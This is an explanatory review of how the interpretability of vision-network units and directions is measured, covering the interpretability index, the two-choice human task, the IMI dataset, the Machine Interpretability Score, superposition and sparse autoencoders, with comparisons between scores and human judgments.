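# Measuring the interpretability of vision-model neurons by image similarity

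## Background: how people's understanding of a single neuron is measured

An artificial neural network for vision passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, which each compute one number from the numbers they receive. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how such a network processes its input, and a natural first step is to ask what each neuron responds to. Neuroscientists have asked the same question about brain cells since the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that fire for lines of a particular orientation.

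Researchers usually judge whether a neuron is interpretable by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and deciding by eye whether they have something in common. In the arXiv preprint *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (October 2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues object that this judgment is subjective and has to be made by hand for every neuron. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. Klindt and colleagues propose the interpretability index, a score that a computer can calculate from the similarity of images, and use it to test whether combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than single ones. They checked the similarity measure behind the score against experiments in which people try to predict what excites a neuron. How much the score can be trusted therefore depends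 partly on what those experiments measure.

### Units, directions and the images that excite them

Many vision networks are convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters across the image and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Averaging each map gives one number per filter. A *unit* is either a single neuron or one of these averaged maps (a channel), so it always gives one number per image.

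A layer with N units turns each image into a list of N numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the *activation space*, where each unit is one axis. A researcher can also measure where images fall along a *direction*, a line through the space that mixes several units. If f(x) is the list of activations for image x, the response along direction u is the dot product f(x) · u, which is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by its weight in u. A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

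The *maximally exciting images* (MEIs) of a unit or direction are the images in a dataset that produce the highest response. The term can also mean synthetic images generated to maximize a unit's response. Klindt and colleagues define the term in this second sense but use real images from a dataset.

Their opening illustration has two neurons and images of horses, cars and cats. The invented numbers below show the geometry for two units, with zero as each unit's average activity. The last two columns give the response along two mixed directions, with weights (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6).

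| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Car" direction (0.8, −0.6) | "Cat" direction (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Horse | 0 | 1.0 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

Unit 1 responds equally to cars and cats, so its MEIs would be a mix of both. Unit 2 detects horses fairly well, but it also responds to cats. Along the car direction, cars score much higher than everything else, so a person looking at the top images would see only cars.

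### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Unit 1 has *mixed selectivity*, also called polysemanticity, which means that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case cars and cats. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a real neuron that fires for both. Researchers looked at many images that excite neurons of this kind and found only cats and cars. If the neuron responded to a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, then snakes and ferrets should excite it too.

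That check works only if somebody thinks of the right property. A commenter on Lawrence Chan's post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (April 2024) imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who never studied thermodynamics would think it responds to warmth and, for no apparent reason, to gases mixing. So what counts as "unrelated" always depends on who is looking. Klindt and colleagues accept this and define a feature pragmatically as whatever people can discern in experiments.

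The *superposition hypothesis* is a popular explanation for why networks have mixed units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tested it on very small networks. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of N dimensions has room for only N directions at exact right angles, but when N is large, it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles.

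The test used a network that has to compress a list of n features, x, into m dimensions, where m is less than n, and then recover it. The compression step is h = Wx, and the recovery step is x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it stores more than m features when the features are absent from most inputs. When Elhage and colleagues gave it two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon.

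The drawback is interference. In the table above, a horse scores 0.60 along the cat direction even though no cat is present. This interference is tolerable when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and the ReLU can filter out small false signals. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks.

Superposition is a stronger claim than "features do not line up with single units", though people often confuse the two. If we remove the horses from the example and place cars at (0.7, −0.7) and cats at (0.7, 0.7), unit 1 still responds equally to both. But the two features are at right angles in two dimensions, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them perfectly. This is mixed selectivity without superposition. In superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.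 Chan describes two other ways to get mixed units without superposition. The network may represent features non-linearly, so that they are not directions, or it may memorise inputs in a dense code without anything one would want to call a feature. He has no demonstrated case of either in a real network, and he suspects that superposition does cause a substantial part of the mixed selectivity researchers observe. Still, a mixed direction that makes more sense than any single unit is equally expected under superposition and under a plain rotation.

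### The two-choice task

None of this quantifies how well a person understands a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did so in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by testing how well people could predict a unit's activations.

One side of the screen shows a participant nine reference images that strongly excite the unit, and the other side shows nine that excite it least. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One excites the unit strongly and the other hardly at all, or negatively. The participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly exciting set and rates their confidence on a three-point scale. Nobody tells them what the unit is supposed to detect, and they never have to put it into words. The share of correct answers is called the *human interpretability score*. It runs from about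 0.5, which is what guessing would give, to 1 for a unit whose strongly exciting image participants always pick.

Borowski and colleagues evaluated feature visualization, which synthesizes an image that maximally excites a unit. They included ordinary photographs as a baseline that they expected the synthetic images to beat. In their main experiment, which used units from the image classifier GoogLeNet, ten participants scored close to chance with no references, 82% with synthetic references, and 92% with photographs. They also answered faster with photographs than with synthetic images. This is why later work, including that of Klindt and colleagues, relies on real images.

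A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the display. Participants were correct 73% of the time when they saw a single strongly exciting photograph, and 91% of the time when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly exciting ones. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people, which made it possible to recruit participants cheaply online. The weakly exciting images also helped, and three participants said that these were important to their decisions. When Borowski and colleagues looked through the individual units, they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image", and could not explain why.

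### The ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability dataset

Klindt and colleagues took their human data from a much larger version of this experiment. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) investigated whether larger networks and training sets make units easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more units and might rely less on superposition, and networks trained on more data tend to make more human-like decisions.

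The study compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on the roughly one million labelled photographs of ImageNet, others on 400 million images from the web. The study sampled 84 units from each model, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the late layers, which have more units, would not dominate. Thirty people judged each unit, spread over several sets of images so that no unit's score depended on one particular image.

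The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each did at least five practice trials and then 40 real ones, with five easy trials mixed in to catch anyone clicking at random. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, and 76,000 passed all the quality checks. About 10,000 of the rejected responses were excluded only because the worker had taken part before. The study cost around $12,000. The released dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI), covers 767 units.

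People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the references were photographs. Scale did not improve their accuracy. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newer designs (ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, which replaces convolutions with a different mechanism) did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then. Units within the same model differed a good deal from one another, which makes IMI useful for testing an automatic score.

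The 80 percent accuracy comes from the easiest possible version of the task, which uses query images from the very ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme queries for two models, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with the image-and-text method CLIP, while keeping the references at the extremes. Accuracy fell sharply when the strong query was at the 99th percentile of activations, even though such an image still excites the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. With synthetic references, accuracy fell nearly to chance. It dropped further at the 95th percentile, and the units that people had found easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy with less extreme queries.

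The harder version of the task might be unfair if a unit's strongest responses formed a separate cluster, because references from that cluster would reveal little about images outside it. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at 15 GoogLeNet units and found that the activations formed one smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top. This is only partly reassuring, because GoogLeNet was not one of the two models in the harder test, and what the images show could change even where the activations are distributed smoothly. For example, a unit might respond to cars at its peak and to cats a little below it. Whether or not the harder version is fair, a high score in the easy task shows only that people can recognise a unit's extremes, not that they understand what it does across ordinary images.

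More recently, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants can succeed by elimination. For example, if the weakly exciting images are full of corn and one query shows corn, a participant can choose the other query without knowing what the unit detects. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly exciting references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Without elimination, accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

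Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores are not comparable between models. In IMI, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when the new baselines are subtracted, with a gain of about 27 points against 23 for ResNet-50. Dividing each gain by the maximum possible gain above the baseline instead gives roughly 57% for both models. The objection to comparing raw scores holds under both calculations, because part of every score reflects what people learned about the images a unit does *not* respond to, and that part differs between models.

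IMI has a more basic gap for Klindt and colleagues' question, because all 767 of its entries are single units. Zimmermann and colleagues explicitly assume that features lie along the axes of activation space. They defend this by noting that people beat chance on single units, but grant that this does not rule out other codes. Nobody had collected human answers for directions that combine units, and doing so on any scale would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing just the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000, and the number of possible directions is unlimited. They released IMI partly so that others could build an automatic substitute for the human participants. The interpretability index was an early attempt, and *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) followed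 it with the Machine Interpretability Score.

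## The interpretability index and its match with human judgments

To score a direction, Klindt and colleagues take the five images in the dataset that excite it most and measure how similar they are to one another. If the top images look alike, a person should be able to see what the direction detects. The *interpretability index* of a direction u is

II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

where x₁ to x_M are the direction's MEIs, M is 5, and sim is some measure of how similar two images are. Both sums run over all M images, so every pair counts twice, and the total also includes each image's similarity to itself.

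In a smaller example, three images have pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on some measure of visual difference, and similarity is minus the distance, so an image's similarity to itself is 0. The double sum is 2 × (−0.9) = −1.8, and dividing by 3 gives −0.6, whereas the plain average over the three pairs is −0.3. Klindt and colleagues describe the index as an average, but their formula gives twice the average with three images and four times the average with five. Directions rank in the same order either way, as long as M stays fixed. The values have no natural scale in any case, and the paper reports them in arbitrary units.

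The choice of sim matters much more. Klindt and colleagues consider three measures:

- *Colour.* Average each image's red, green and blue values over all its pixels, and compare the averages. Two photographs of a lawn come out as similar even if one shows a dog and the other a tractor.
- *LPIPS* (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure from 2018. Despite its name, it is a distance. Both images go through a network that has already learned to classify images, such as AlexNet or VGG. LPIPS is the distance between the two sets of feature maps at several layers, scaled by learned weights and added up.
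- *Label.* The similarity is 1 if the two images belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. If a direction's top five images are three dogs and two trucks, four of the ten pairs match.

A direction can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, if its top images show sky, sea and a blue car, it will have a high colour score and a low label score. All three measures also compare whole images, which is a problem for directions that detect a small part of the scene. Someone who sees a bicycle, a pram and a lorry may notice the wheels at once, but the index could be low because almost everything else in the pictures differs.

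### A program in place of the participant

Human answers existed only for single units, so Klindt and colleagues could not compare the index with people's performance on mixed directions. Instead, they wrote a program to do the two-choice task, a procedure they call *in-silico psychophysics*. The program compares both query images with the nine strongly exciting reference images and picks the query that is most similar to any single reference. For example, if the nearest reference is at an LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the first query and 0.35 from the second, it picks the first. The direction's accuracy is the share of correct picks.

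Unlike the human participants, the program ignores the weakly exciting images, so it cannot succeed by elimination.

This accuracy could have served as the interpretability score, and it would have been closer to what the human experiments measure. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index because the program often makes too few mistakes for its accuracy to distinguish good directions from very good ones. The accuracy also takes longer to compute. The matching rule probably contributes to the high accuracy. If a unit responds to both cars and cats, a new picture of a cat only has to resemble one of the reference cats, so the program can get every trial right even though the unit has mixed selectivity. Every car-and-cat pair lowers the index for such a unit.

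### Agreement with people

Klindt and colleagues gave the program the queries that IMI participants had answered for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and compared its choices with theirs. The program used LPIPS distances from five layers of AlexNet. They made the comparison separately for units from four stages of the ResNet50, from early to late.

They report the agreement as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the classifier has to predict which image people picked. The AUC reached 0.71 in the first two stages and was lower in the last two. GoogLeNet and the CLIP-trained ResNet50 also showed the best agreement in early layers. One likely reason is that early units respond to colours and textures, which LPIPS captures well, while later units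 respond to kinds of object that can look very different across photographs.

An AUC of 0.71 is modest, but a perfect 1 was not realistic, because even a program that made no mistakes would disagree with people on the roughly one in five trials they got wrong. Klindt and colleagues call the measure a good first proxy with room for improvement.

The test shows that LPIPS distances predict people's choices in individual trials to some extent, but not that units with a high index are the ones people find easy. Showing that would require comparing the index with the human interpretability score unit by unit. The IMI data would have allowed this comparison, but the paper does not report one.

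Because agreement was best in early layers, Klindt and colleagues limited their main analysis to the first stage of a ResNet50. But they used one trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, and nobody had collected human answers for this network. Using the index there assumes that the agreement found with ImageNet photographs also holds for much smaller images and a network trained on them.

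### The Machine Interpretability Score

Klindt then started a follow-up project with two researchers who had worked on the two-choice experiments. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann and colleagues based the score on the two-choice task and compared the score with people's results for each unit.

Call the strongly exciting reference images E⁺ and the weakly exciting ones E⁻, and call the two queries q⁺ and q⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query and the images in a set. The calculation first finds how much closer each query is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

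Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 at zero. The *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS) is the average of p over 20 tasks with different images. For each unit, the 200 most exciting images supply 180 references and 20 queries, with the most extreme images used as references. The 200 least exciting images are divided in the same way.

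The constant α sets how confident the choices are. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to 5% of the units in IMI so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones. They report a value of 0.16, which cannot be right if α multiplies the difference, as in the printed formula. The similarities are cosines, between −1 and 1, so p could not exceed about 0.66, yet some units have scores of 0.99. Perhaps their code divides the difference by α instead.

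The MIS differs from the 2023 program in three ways. It gives partial credit, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one and the score is less likely to hit a ceiling. It uses the average similarity to the references instead of the best match, so a unit that responds to both cars and cats loses points. It also uses the weakly exciting images, which brings it closer to what people do, but elimination can then raise the score, as it does for people.

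The biggest improvement came from a better similarity measure, *DreamSim* (2023), which runs each image through several modern vision networks and takes the cosine similarity of the results. Its developers had fine-tuned these networks on people's judgments of which images look alike. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS with DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS, an older measure that compares structure and texture. Across the units in IMI, the correlation with the human interpretability score was about 0.5 with LPIPS, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.80 with DreamSim.

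A correlation of 1 was not achievable because the human scores are noisy. If the true chance of a correct answer is 80%, a score based on 30 answers will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this noise and estimated that the best possible correlation was about 0.82. DreamSim's correlation is so close to this limit that showing further improvement might require more human data.

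These figures are also relevant to the interpretability index, though they do not transfer directly because the MIS uses a different formula. The MIS computed with LPIPS had a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, so it accounted for about a quarter of their variation, compared with almost two thirds when computed with DreamSim. This comparison is the nearest thing to a unit-by-unit test of LPIPS.

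The choice of measure hardly matters when the scores are averaged over a whole model. All three then correlate with human results at about 0.98, since errors on individual units largely cancel out. But much of this correlation probably comes from the gap between the easy and harder versions of the task, because the 14 conditions compared include both and the nine models barely differed on the easy version. An index based on LPIPS may be adequate for comparing large groups of units and still be unreliable for deciding which of two units is clearer.

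Zimmermann and colleagues also tested predictions about units that nobody had judged yet. They computed the MIS for the remaining units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Then 236 people on Mechanical Turk did the two-choice task for these units. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values: highest on the high group, lowest on the low group, and in between on the randomly chosen units from IMI. The correlation across the new units was 0.85. Picking units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, so this figure does not show that the MIS is more accurate on ordinary units. The test is still the most convincing evidence for any of these scores, because the predictions came before the human answers.

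Because the score needs no human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could evaluate more than 70 million units in 835 models. This took roughly 1,000 GPU hours, and they estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. Units in wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher on average. The superposition hypothesis would predict this, but Zimmermann and colleagues caution that width may correlate with other properties, such as a layer's depth.

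The MIS can be computed for any direction, as the index can. Its human validation, however, comes entirely from single units.

### Later scores based on the similarity of top images

Two scores from 2025 are closer to the original index because they measure how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, argue that a fixed number of top images suits some units better than others, because some respond to a much narrower range of images. Their monosemanticity score therefore uses every image in a large set. It is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's activations for the two images, after the activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The similarity is the cosine between the images' representations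 in DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels.

To check the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images of two units side by side and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". 71 people took part, and each of the 1,000 questions received three answers. The majority answer matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose above 90% for the largest differences. The questions covered small and large differences about equally, so overall agreement would be lower if most of the units compared had similar scores.

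This tests a pairwise similarity score more directly than anything in the 2023 paper. But the participants judged whether images look alike, and never had to predict what a unit would respond to. Their answers support the similarity measure but don't show whether a set of similar images lets someone understand the unit. The two-choice task comes closer to measuring that understanding.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar measure called clarity. SemanticLens is a set of tools for searching and describing the units of a network, and clarity is the average cosine similarity over all distinct pairs of a unit's top images. The calculation is almost the same as the interpretability index, but it uses a newer similarity measure and a true average. Before comparing the images, Dreyer and colleagues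 crop them to the region that contributed to the unit's response. This should help with cases like the wheels, where the rest of the picture is irrelevant.

Dreyer and colleagues asked participants to rate how easy it was to understand the common theme of a set of image patches, and to choose the clearer of two sets. Each session also included control questions in which one set was a random mixture from many units. They dropped participants who got fewer than 70% of the controls right, which left 74 of 90 sessions. They report correlations above 0.74 between their computed measures and human judgments. These ratings are closer to interpretability than similarity judgments are, though people can feel they understand a theme and still be wrong about what the unit will do.

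### Optimising for the score

Dreyer and colleagues already use their measures to choose how to train networks. When they added a penalty that keeps most activations low, clarity rose in almost all the networks they tried. Zimmermann and colleagues open their paper with the remark that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and they want to go further by training networks directly for interpretability. This would need a version of the MIS that gradient-based training can use.

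They also warn that no automatic score will match human judgment completely, and that optimising for one could produce networks that score very well but that people still cannot understand. Anyone who took the high score as proof of transparency would then trust the network more than they should. The interpretability index would be especially easy to inflate because it depends on only five images. A unit could get an excellent score by responding most strongly to five nearly identical photographs, however it responded to the rest of the dataset.

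## Single neurons compared with directions in a convolutional network

Klindt and colleagues used the index to test whether directions that mix units have more coherent top images, the images that activate them most, than single units. The first stage of their ResNet50 has 256 channels, so each CIFAR-10 image became a point in a 256-dimensional activation space. They used five methods to find directions in this space, then scored both these directions and the 256 units.

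### How the methods find directions

K-means, a method that sorts points into K groups, did best. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Klindt and colleagues measured nearness by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two points, measured from the origin. Two images therefore count as near if they excite the units in the same proportions, even if one excites every unit twice as strongly. Each final centre defines a direction, which is the line from the origin through that centre.

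Three of the other methods are standard ways of summarising data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the images vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose responses are as statistically independent as possible. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) rebuilds each image's activations as a sum of a limited set of patterns, using no negative numbers.

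The fifth method was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that encodes the activations in a hidden layer and then reconstructs them. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · (sum of the absolute hidden activations)

where a larger λ pushes more of the hidden activations to zero. Each hidden unit provides one direction, and the hope is that it stands for one feature. Klindt and colleagues tried several sizes of hidden layer and several values of λ, and trained each version for 200 passes over 50,000 images.

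### Scores for units and directions

The K-means directions had the highest average index, −0.0159. The best autoencoder reached −0.0188, which was also better than the single units. The scores are negative because LPIPS is a distance. If similarity is minus that distance, the top images of the K-means directions were about 15% closer to one another than those of the best autoencoder. Nobody knows how much easier to understand that would make the images.

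K-means scored equally well with 128, 256 and 512 clusters, and Klindt and colleagues used 256 for most comparisons to match the number of units. K-means scored better than single units whichever layer of the LPIPS network they used to compare images.

They then split the units at the median index and ran K-means separately on the more interpretable and less interpretable halves, with 128 clusters each. In both halves the clusters scored higher than the units, and the two sets of clusters scored about the same. Units that are hard to interpret individually can therefore separate coherent groups of images together.

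The index covers only the top five images, so Klindt and colleagues also compared units and clusters on the in-silico two-choice task. They made the task harder by taking images from a narrower band in the middle of each unit's range, for example between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Accuracy fell for both, but the clusters were more accurate than the units at every level of difficulty. Their advantage was largest when the program compared images by average colour, smaller with LPIPS and smallest with class labels. At this early layer, the clusters seem to group images by colour more than by object.

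### Adding units in pairs

A cluster direction can involve all 256 units. To see whether much simpler combinations also help, Klindt and colleagues added the responses of two units at a time, after rescaling each unit to have the same mean and spread. They define the *synergy* of units a and b as

Synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

so a pair has positive synergy only if the sum scores higher than the better of the two units. In this invented example, each unit responds to two kinds of object:

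| Image | Unit a | Unit b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Horse | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The top images for unit a show cars and cats, and those for unit b show cars and horses. The top images for the sum of the two units show only cars. If II(a) is −0.030, II(b) is −0.026 and II(a + b) is −0.018, the synergy is 0.008. Pairing b with a much clearer unit, with an index of −0.015, might give a sum with an index of −0.021 and a synergy of −0.006.

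Most of the 32,640 possible pairs of the 256 units had negative synergy, but a good fraction had positive synergy. Pairs with correlated responses had slightly higher synergy on average, though some uncorrelated pairs also gained a lot. The units that were clearest on their own gained least from their best partner. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the second unit only adds noise to a clean signal. Part of this pattern is built into the formula, because the sum must score higher to count as a gain when one unit is already clear. Some of the gains may also be luck, since each score is based on five images and there are thousands of pairs to choose from. Checking the best pairs on new images would show how many of the gains are real.

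Klindt and colleagues also ask why any single unit should be interpretable. They reason that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so for some images only one unit stays above zero and has to represent the image by itself. They therefore expected units that are often active alone to be more interpretable. Consistent with this, they found that units whose activity rises and falls with the rest of the layer tend to have a lower index.

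### The same comparison before training

Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison on an untrained copy of their network, which had random weights and no learned features, and found that clusters were already more interpretable than single units. The gap alone is therefore not evidence that training packs learned features into overlapping directions. Even random filters give similar pictures similar activations, and that may be enough for clustering to find coherent groups.

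In the untrained network, colour was the best predictor of which images excited a unit or cluster. Class labels predicted the responses better after training than before.

Zimmermann and colleagues saw something similar when they tracked the MIS of single units while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Before training, the average score was already above chance, and the units depended heavily on colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined for the rest of training while the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, which helps a little with recognising fish, and later replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder for people to understand. If so, a high score can mean only that a unit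 detects something simple.

### Do clearer directions show superposition?

Klindt and colleagues describe their results as consistent with superposition. However, K-means may group similar-looking images by construction. Two analyses in the appendix rank a cluster's images by their distance from its centre, whereas the main text defines a direction's response as a dot product. The two rankings can disagree. Suppose a centre lies at (0.6, 0.8), image A lies on it, and image B lies at (3, 0.5). B has the larger dot product with the centre (2.2 against 1.0) but is farther from it (2.4 against 0).

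Images close to a cluster centre have similar values on all 256 units, whereas the top images of a single unit only need to share one high value. LPIPS also compares images by their activations in a network, so images that are close in one network's early layer are likely to be close in LPIPS too. A cluster could therefore get a high index without corresponding to any feature the network uses. The synergy results largely avoid this problem, because adding two units gives an ordinary direction.

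Klindt and colleagues have some evidence that closeness is not the whole explanation. They moved step by step between pairs of widely separated centres and computed the index from the images nearest to each point along the way. The index was high at both centres and dropped sharply in between, so the nearest neighbours of an arbitrary point do not always look alike. But K-means places its centres where images are plentiful, and there may be few images halfway between two distant clusters. The five images nearest to a point there could then be far from it and from one another. A better control would use randomly chosen images as centres, since these also tend to fall where images are plentiful.

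Klindt and colleagues also draw evidence from their autoencoders. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had trained the same kind of autoencoder on artificial data with known features, and measured how well it recovered them at different levels of sparsity. Klindt and colleagues plotted the index against sparsity for their own autoencoders and got a "remarkably similar" curve. They suggest that the index may be a good stand-in for the recovery of true features. The resemblance is only indirect support, because a badly chosen λ could worsen an autoencoder's results on many measures. Also, if a higher index means better recovery, then K-means recovers features better than an autoencoder does, which is odd because K-means puts each image in a single group, while superposition assumes that an image can contain several features at once.

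This mismatch matters for counting features. A layer might have two units, one for "blue" and one for "round", and be shown images that are blue, round or both. The images would form three clusters, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). K-means would find three coherent directions in a two-dimensional space, not all at right angles. This would look just like superposition, even though the layer has only two features, each with its own unit. So the equally good scores with 512 clusters do not show that the layer stores 512 features.

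A rotation of the axes remains the other possible explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that principal components in AlexNet are more interpretable than single units and explain more completely what the network does. Principal components never outnumber the units, so their advantage does not require superposition. K-means scored higher than PCA in the ResNet50, but that does not rule out a rotation, because PCA is only one of many possible rotations.

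### Sparse autoencoders and the MIS

Later work has concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which allow several features per image. Zimmermann and colleagues trained two kinds on a GoogLeNet layer and found no strong benefit over the original units, which already had an average MIS of 0.912. The units in a ResNet50 layer averaged 0.854, which left more room for improvement, and autoencoders with ten times as many hidden units as the layer raised the average to as much as 0.922.

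Every autoencoder setting tested on the ResNet-50 layer scored higher than the original units. The score was 0.892 with about 233 features active at once, 0.922 with 41, and 0.918 with 35, so sparsity seems to help up to a point. But the best of these scores is no higher than the average for the ResNet-50 trained for one epoch, so a high MIS alone is not enough to conclude that an autoencoder has found the features of a mature network.

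### Tests with people

The 2023 paper shows the top images of five units and five K-means clusters, taken from matching positions in the two rankings to avoid cherry-picking. The clusters look more coherent, but no participants judged the K-means directions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, gave people the two-choice task for both single units and directions.

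They started with 80 units from across a ResNet50 and found a matching direction for each. To do this, they took the 300 images that excited the unit most, used NMF to break down the whole layer's activations for those images into ten patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. Each participant completed 40 trials and saw either units or directions. The first experiment used the ordinary task. In the second, the weakly exciting references came from the same or related object categories as the strongly exciting ones, which made it harder to succeed by elimination. The third repeated this with 80 units from VGG16, an older convolutional network. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the study successfully.

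| Experiment | Network | Correct, single units | Correct, directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the ResNet50, the advantage of directions grew from about 5 to 9 points when the categories matched, so elimination does not explain it. However, Colin and colleagues think their control only partly removed the shortcut. They also found that the directions influenced the network's output at least as much as the units did.

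This is the best evidence that people find some mixed directions clearer than single units. The comparison favours directions somewhat, because each one was the most common of ten patterns, while the units were not selected in this way. The advantage also increased with depth, because accuracy on directions was higher in later layers of both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while accuracy on units showed no reliable trend. Klindt and colleagues had studied only an early stage, where these results suggest the benefit would be smallest.

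Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each direction aligned with a single unit, on a scale where 1 means the direction is a single unit. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, and they interpret ResNet50's lower value as a sign of more superposition. But the value would also fall if the features were rotated relative to the units without outnumbering them. Ten patterns from 300 images cannot show whether a layer has more features than units, and the researchers leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work.

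Later human studies of sparse autoencoders covered whole layers but did not compare the features with single units. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues trained autoencoders on the final layers of six vision transformers. Most of the autoencoders had 7,680 features. Participants saw the photographs that most activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active, and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. They could not answer by elimination because there was no second image to rule out. On a scale where chance is 50, the features of a standard supervised transformer scored 86. The four models with broader pretraining scored between 71 and 80, with DINOv2 the lowest. Colin, Oliver and Serre report the same scores, based on 228 participants, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

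In a second task, people described features in their own words. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of these agreed the least. This is a reason for caution about relying on images that merely look coherent, as in the five examples from 2023. Features active in a small part of the image were easier to locate, but the index does not account for the size of the active area.

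### Disagreement between automatic scores

If similarity between top images is a good measure of interpretability, it should agree with other automatic measures. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* on 27 combinations of three kinds of sparse autoencoder, three vision models and three image datasets. One measure was the monosemanticity score, which, like the index, depends on how similar a feature's images are to one another. Another was an autointerpretability score adapted from work on language models. To compute it, they divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and use a model to caption every square. From the captions and activations for five images, a language model generates a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then uses it to predict the activations for ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted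 and actual activations.

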